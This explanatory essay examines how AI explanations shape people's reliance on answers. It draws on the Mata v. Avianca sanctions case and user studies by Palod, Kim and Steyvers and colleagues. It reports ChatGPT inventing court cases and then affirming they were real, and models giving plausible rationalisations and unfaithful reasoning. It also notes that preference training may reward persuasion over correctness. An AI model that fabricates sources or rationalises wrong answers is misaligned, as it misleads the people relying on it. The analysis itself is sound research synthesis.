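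Requiring developers to give their reasons would not fully solve the problem either. A company asked in 2026 why it chose a filter in 2023 may give a plausible reason that played no part in the choice, as the people in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments did. Records made at the time, such as the filter versions the developer tried and the test results it had when it chose one, would be better evidence. An auditor with access to the data could then run the rejected versions and see which pages each would have kept.

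## How plausible explanations mislead people

Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, asked ChatGPT whether court cases it had invented were real, and it replied that they were. His firm represented Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca because a serving cart had hit his knee on a flight. Avianca argued that Mata had sued too late. The judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) describes how Schwartz looked for cases to answer this argument. He assumed that ChatGPT was "like a super search engine" and typed requests such as "show me more cases". ChatGPT produced excerpts from cases that did not exist, and Schwartz used them in a court filing that a colleague signed.

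The invented cases looked authentic to Schwartz because they had captions, detailed facts and the names of judges from the right places. Castel, a federal judge, called the legal analysis in one of them, *Varghese*, "gibberish". The case starts as a claim about one man's death and turns into another man's complaint that an airline wouldn't let him on a flight. Schwartz found it plausible because he had always worked in state courts and didn't know this area of federal law.

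It is less clear that ChatGPT's reply about the cases misled him. In May 2023, he cited its replies to the court as assurance that the cases were reliable. In June, he said that he had asked ChatGPT only after Judge Castel demanded an explanation, when he already suspected that *Varghese* was fake, and that the reply had confirmed his suspicion. He had also searched for the full case but couldn't find it. Castel held the conflicting accounts against him, found that he had acted in bad faith, and ordered him, his colleague and their firm to pay $5,000.

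If the May account is true, Schwartz believed the reply. If the June account is true, he didn't, but he had still stood by the cases for weeks after Avianca's lawyers reported that they couldn't find them. People sometimes use a system's output in ways that don't match their beliefs about the system, so researchers measure belief and behavior separately.

### Trust, reliance and discrimination

Trust is how much people say they believe in a system, often on a scale from 1 to 7. Reliance is how often they follow it. Discrimination is how much more often they follow it when it is right than when it is wrong:

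discrimination = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

Suppose Anna and Ben each see 20 answers from an AI system, ten right and ten wrong. Both accept eight of the right answers, but Anna also accepts eight of the wrong ones, while Ben accepts three. Anna relies on the system more than Ben does, but her discrimination (the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones) is zero, and his is 50 percentage points. Both might rate their trust in the system 5 out of 7, in which case a survey would not show the difference.

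When half of the answers are wrong, the share of correct judgments is 50% plus half the discrimination. Anna therefore judges 50% of the answers correctly, which is no better than chance, and Ben judges 75% correctly.

Sun treats an explanation's practical value, such as whether it leads to more accurate decisions, as a quality called utility, separate from faithfulness and plausibility. By this standard, more reliance on a model's answers is good only if people also get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An explanation can make people accept more wrong answers and still improve their judgment if it makes them accept even more of the right ones.

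### Judging answers to hard problems

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people on problems from a very difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but would rarely be able to check it by solving the problem themselves.

Participants, in five groups of 25, each saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek's R1. Four answers were right and four were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right. One group saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw one kind of explanation: R1's written reasoning, a summary of it by another model, a one-sided argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against the answer. A third model wrote the arguments after R1 had answered.

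The main measure was false trust, the share of the answers judged correct by users that are in fact wrong:

false trust = wrong answers judged correct / all answers judged correct

The paper also reports how often each group accepted right and wrong answers. Subtracting one from the other gives the discrimination.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination in points | False trust |
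|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| One-sided argument | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. The results partly support this for the one-sided argument, which raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points, but not for written reasoning. People who saw the reasoning accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, and they told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw arguments for and against.

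The paper's figures for accuracy and recall provide a check. Accuracy is the share of correct judgments, and recall is the share of right answers that people accepted. Since half of the answers were wrong,

accuracy = ½ × recall + ½ × (1 − share of wrong answers accepted)

share of wrong answers accepted = 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy

When people saw the written reasoning, recall was 76.0% and accuracy was 60.4%, which means they accepted 55% of the wrong answers. The same calculation gives 53% for the answer alone, 52% for the summary, 58% for the one-sided argument and 47% for arguments for and against. These figures differ slightly from those in the table, but in both sets, adding written reasoning to the answer raised acceptance of wrong answers by at most two points and acceptance of right answers by about 15.

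False trust is hard to interpret alone because it depends on how many right answers people accept, as well as how many wrong ones. With the one-sided argument, people accepted more wrong answers than with no explanation, but false trust fell from 47.3% to 43.9% because they also accepted many more right answers. Palod and colleagues write in their introduction that written reasoning and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust, but in their results it was highest with no explanation. They suggest that people with little knowledge can't tell right answers from wrong ones when they see only the answer, which would mean the explanations helped.

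Chance could account for many of these differences. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a gap of up to 14 points between two groups would be within the usual 95% margin of error. The gap between no explanation and arguments for and against was seven points. The effect of written reasoning on right answers just exceeds its margin of about 13 points. But both margins are too narrow, because they are calculated as if every judgment were independent, and each person made eight.

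The effects may also depend on what people already know. Before seeing each answer, participants reported whether they could solve the problem. When they said they knew the answer immediately, they judged 80% of R1's answers correctly with no explanation and 61.5% with arguments for and against. When they thought they might solve it given time, they judged 47% correctly with no explanation and 64% with the arguments. Arguments on both sides might confuse someone who already knows the answer, but these subgroups are too small to establish this.

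### Explanations and sources for factual questions

Researchers had noticed the problem before chatbots became common. Palod and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and others in which explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI system's recommendations, whether or not the system was right.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with language models and a larger sample of 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. The researchers prepared its responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity, a search engine built on language models. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

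The researchers got the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when that answer was wrong, so the explanations were rationalisations by design.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
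| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

Discrimination starts below zero because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong. Without help, people often thought the wrong answer was more likely than the right one.

Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by almost five. Acceptance rose more for right answers, as in the study of exam problems, but Kim and colleagues do not report that difference as significant. It is safer to conclude that explanations made people rely more on Theta in general.

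Participants thought the explanations justified wrong answers about as well as right ones, rating the justification 5.51 and 5.52 on average on a scale from 1 to 7. Explanations of wrong answers also made people more confident in their own final answers. Only 28% wanted to ask Theta a follow-up question when it explained a wrong answer, compared with 65% when it gave neither an explanation nor sources, so fewer people would have had the chance to discover the error by asking.

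Links to sources had a better effect. Compared with the answer alone, they raised acceptance of right answers by six points and lowered acceptance of wrong answers by ten. Many participants wrote that they changed their answer because a source contradicted Theta. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but opened none. Some of this gap may exist because careful people are more likely to open links.

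Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and some wrote that just having links made an answer more credible. The links in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, but commercial systems sometimes invent web addresses or cite pages that don't support their statements. Kim and colleagues warn that such links could make wrong answers seem more credible.

Contradictions within an explanation also make people less likely to accept a wrong answer. ChatGPT contradicted itself in three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers. In one, it said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. People still accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. The researchers did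 not assign the contradictions at random, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

Kim and colleagues note that a smaller fact-checking study by Si and others, with 16 people in each condition, also found that explanations increased reliance on wrong answers and that inconsistencies reduced it.

### Length and expressions of doubt

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examines whether explanations convey how likely the model is to be right. For multiple-choice questions, the probability a model assigns to its answer can be a reasonable guide to accuracy, but chatbot users normally don't see it and must judge from the text.

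The study's 301 participants read explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own probabilities in two ways. The *calibration gap* is the difference in how closely the two sets of probabilities match the model's real accuracy. The *discrimination gap* is the difference in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. In the paper's illustration, the model gives its answer a 46% probability of being correct, but a person who reads the explanation puts it at 95%.

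People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. This matters for written reasoning and research reports, which can run to many pages.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations in three lengths, expressing low, medium or high confidence. Both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's own probability, so that an answer with a low probability came with an expression of doubt.

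This remedy makes the explanation more faithful in one respect, because the wording reflects how confident the model is in its answer, which the ordinary explanation leaves out. It can't help when the model assigns a high probability to a wrong answer, since the wording would then be confident too. The reader also still doesn't learn why the model chose the answer.

### Whether people notice an unfaithful explanation

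People can be wrong about how a model reached its answer as well as about whether the answer is right. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine thought its responses gave at least a partly faithful account of how it had reached its answers. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected the idea.

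Some of the nine found step-by-step working in a mathematics answer convincing, while others were convinced by the sources. One said that a citation implies "I'm giving you this information because it came from this source". This reader was assuming citation faithfulness, meaning that the model actually drew its answer from the source it cited, which nobody can confirm by opening the link.

Palod and colleagues asked their participants whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer.

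| Explanation | Share of responses rating it helpful |
|---|---|
| One-sided argument | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 64.0% |
| Written reasoning | 56.5% |

Participants rated the one-sided argument best, although it was written by a different model that had seen only the problem and R1's answer, not how R1 reached it. They rated R1's written reasoning worst, although it was the only one of the four explanations that existed before the answer and could have helped produce it. That reasoning may not have been faithful either, since written reasoning can omit important influences. But the participants couldn't know which explanation described R1's process, so they were evidently rating how clear the explanations were.

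When people found R1's reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers but judged only 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Palod and colleagues point out that most answers in the unhelpful group were wrong, so distrusting them was usually right. Muddled reasoning may be a useful warning, like the contradictions in Kim's experiment. A developer who tidies up the reasoning for readers could remove that warning without correcting the answer.

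A 2024 study by Sharma and others compared faithful and unfaithful explanations more directly. Palod and colleagues report that people who saw one response at a time rated responses with unfaithful explanations as no less trustworthy than responses with faithful ones. People usually do see only one explanation. If a bank rejects an applicant because of her postcode but tells her the reason was her income, she has no second explanation to compare it with.

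Someone can also write an explanation to mislead people on purpose, as Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) show in *When AI Persuades*.

### The effect of training on people's preferences

Explanations may be convincing partly because developers train models on people's judgments. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict these choices, then adjusts the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly.

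This process rewards right answers if the judges can recognize them. Otherwise, the judges have to go by how a response reads, and the process rewards whatever makes it seem right. This would explain why, as Agarwal and colleagues described, models tend to give plausible explanations rather than faithful ones.

Kim's ratings suggest how strong the incentive to give explanations could be. For wrong answers, adding an explanation raised the average rating of the justification from 2.81 to 5.51 out of 7. Among answers with explanations, the rating was only 0.01 higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Training a model on those ratings would reward it for explaining its answers but hardly at all for getting them right. The imbalance is smaller in real training, because judges compare whole responses and may know the subject or look things up, whereas Kim's participants faced questions chosen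 to be too hard for them.

The evidence that preference training has this effect on actual models is indirect. Kim and colleagues think models explain their answers by default because people prefer longer responses, and they cite psychological research showing that people favour long, detailed explanations. Steyvers's finding that length raises confidence without raising accuracy fits this view. Palod and colleagues only speculate that preference training made the one-sided arguments in their study persuasive. They cite Ibrahim and others, who found that training models to be warm made them less reliable and more likely to agree with the user.

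Studies of the models themselves have found mixed evidence on whether preference training makes explanations less faithful. It made OLMo 3 more likely to omit the cues it followed, but a version of Llama without such training rationalised more than a related version with it.

None of these results measures whether preference training makes people accept more wrong answers. To find out, researchers could show people explanations from the same model before and after the training, keep the answers fixed, and compare how often people accept the wrong ones.

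### Remedies compared by their effects

Some remedies change what a product shows with an answer. The table gives their effects, in percentage points, in the two experiments that counted how often people accepted right and wrong answers.

| Remedy | Compared with | Change in right answers accepted | Change in wrong answers accepted | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show sources | Answer alone | +6.2 | −10.0 | Kim and colleagues |
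| Add sources to an explanation | Explanation alone | +1.7 | −5.9 | Kim and colleagues |
| Remove the explanation | Explanation alone | −11.0 | −4.6 | Kim and colleagues |
| Argue for and against | Answer alone | +7.3 | −7.3 | Palod and colleagues |
| Argue for and against | One-sided argument | −6.3 | −11.1 | Palod and colleagues |

Showing sources is the best-supported remedy. About 300 people judged each combination of answer and supporting material, and the effect of sources on reliance differed significantly between right and wrong answers. Removing explanations is a poor remedy because people then reject more right answers than wrong ones.

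In the study by Palod and colleagues, people accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against. Compared with no explanation, these arguments led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. The summary of the reasoning also did both, though to a lesser extent, even though the researchers say only the arguments for and against did.

This remedy gives the reader an objection to every answer, including the right ones. In one example, R1 solves an integral correctly. The argument against its answer lists mistakes that someone might make, such as working out part of the integral as −1 instead of 1, but none that R1 made. A reader who doesn't know the mathematics would find it difficult to recognise that the objection is baseless.

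Other remedies make people more cautious without making them better judges. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Bo and others in which several interventions reduced reliance on a model's wrong advice but did not improve appropriate reliance. In an older study by Zhang and others, showing an AI system's confidence brought people's trust closer to its accuracy but did not make their decisions more accurate. People could see, for instance, that each answer in a group was 70% likely to be right, but not which ones were wrong. Matching a model's wording to its confidence could have the same limit, although Steyvers and colleagues found that it helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

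The best choice also depends on how often the model is right. In Kim's experiment, people answered correctly more often with sources alone when Theta was wrong (31.8%, compared with 23.1% with sources and an explanation), but less often when it was right (73.4%, compared with 79.9%). If Theta is right with probability r, the two displays lead to equally many correct answers when

0.734r + 0.318(1 − r) = 0.799r + 0.231(1 − r)

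which gives r = 0.57. Below 57% accuracy, sources alone would work better, and above it, people would do better with the explanation as well. This assumes that people treat a more accurate system in the same way, but they would probably accept more of its answers once they noticed that it was usually right.

Counting correct judgments also treats accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right, and people accept right and wrong answers at the rates that Palod and colleagues measured. With the written reasoning, they would accept 5.4 of the ten wrong answers and reject 22.5 of the 90 right ones. With arguments for and against, they would accept 4.7 wrong answers and reject 29.1 right ones. The arguments would prevent less than one wrong acceptance but lead people to reject almost seven more right answers. They would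 be worth showing only if accepting a wrong answer did about nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could be true for a question about a drug dose, but is unlikely for one about a film's release date.
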